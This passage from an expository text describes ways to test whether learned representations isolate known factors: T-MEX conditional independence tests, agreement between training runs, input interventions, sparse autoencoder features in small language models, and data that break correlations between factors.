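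Yao and colleagues therefore tested whether the predicted behaviour was independent of exposure once the true behaviour was known. They trained 2,400 classifiers, with different settings and random seeds, on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and analysed those with accuracy above 80%. Classifiers that passed the test (T-MEX of 0) were more accurate on average than those that failed, and their estimates of the effect were less biased and varied less. A rank test of the difference in bias gave a p-value of 0.0047.

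That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the classifiers used the same videos and image features and so were not independent trials. The result is still useful because it connects the test to an error that matters in a real experiment. The test needs videos labelled with the true behaviour. These videos don't have to represent the whole experiment, as long as the way people chose them did not affect the classifier's errors at a given behaviour and exposure.

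### What a passed test leaves open

Passing a test of conditional independence is weaker evidence than failing one. Yao and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Shah and Peters that, for continuous variables, no valid test of this kind can detect every form of dependence. The test Yao and colleagues used checks for changes in an average, so it can miss a factor that changes only the spread of a coordinate. It also relies on an estimate of how the coordinate depends on the known factors, and a poor estimate can create a false link or hide a real one.

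T-MEX also tests only the factors on the list. If the scanner's brand affects p and nobody recorded the brand, the tests for age and severity may still both come out as expected. If the other factors fully determine one factor, it cannot vary once they are known, so the test will find no link to it even for a coordinate that copies it exactly. Joshi and colleagues include T-MEX in their comparison and conclude that none of the scores they examined is trustworthy in all the settings they tried.

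### Agreement between training runs

Most users of real data have no labels for the factors. The impossibility theorem rules out a general substitute for labels computed from the data alone, but some partial checks are possible.

The easiest test is to train the network several times with different random seeds, match up the coordinates, and measure how well they agree. MCC can measure this agreement, with a second network's coordinates in place of the true factors. If two runs differ by more than order and relabelling, at most one of them can have the right axes. For the rotated Gaussians, a different angle in each run would show that nothing in the training determined the axes.

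Agreement between repeated runs is evidence only of statistical identifiability. For example, repeated runs on people's measurements could all produce coordinates for overall size and proportion instead of foot length and height.

### Changing the input

Someone who can alter the input can test a coordinate without knowing any factor's numerical value. For example, they can photograph an object before and after moving it, under the same lighting. If the supposed colour coordinate changes, it does not follow colour alone. The interventional robustness score of Suter and colleagues (2019), as Locatello and colleagues describe it, quantifies this idea. It measures the largest shift in the representation when one factor is held fixed and another changes, so that many small shifts cannot hide a large one.

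Such tests cover only the changes someone tried, from the starting points they chose. A representation that mixes factors only for unusual images would pass a test on typical ones. Some factors are also hard to change alone. Nobody can make a patient older while keeping the disease fixed, and an edited scan that looks older may also look sicker.

Changing the coordinate instead of the input tests whether the coordinate can control the factor. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied features from sparse autoencoders in two small language models, using generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. By the DCI measures, most features were sensitive to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best performance. Yet increasing the strongest feature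 for one concept often changed other concepts in the model's output too. A feature can therefore be a good measure of a concept but a poor way to control it, so a test of one use is weak evidence about the other.

### Data that break the correlation

If two factors are correlated in ordinary data, a tester can select data in which they are uncorrelated. A hospital could pick equal numbers of mild and severe cases from every age group. A clean severity coordinate would then have no correlation with age, while p would still rise with age. This requires only a rough record of severity and age for the selected patients.

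Mueller and colleagues used this kind of check with their generated sentences. They made two concepts occur together more often in the training data, then measured MCC on separate test sentences without the added correlation. The scores of linear probes, which are trained on labels, stayed steady until the training correlation exceeded about 0.5. The scores of sparse autoencoders trained on the differences between paired sentences stayed steady at every level of correlation, but were lower than the probes' scores over most of the range.

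Breaking one correlation leaves the others in place. If older patients in the selected sample also came from an older scanner, age and scanner would still vary together, and the tester could not tell which of them changed p. The network may also process unfamiliar combinations, such as a young patient with severe disease, differently from the scans it normally receives. Even in decoupled data, a lack of correlation between a coordinate and a factor does not show that the coordinate is unaffected by that factor, as the coin-toss "match" coordinate demonstrates.
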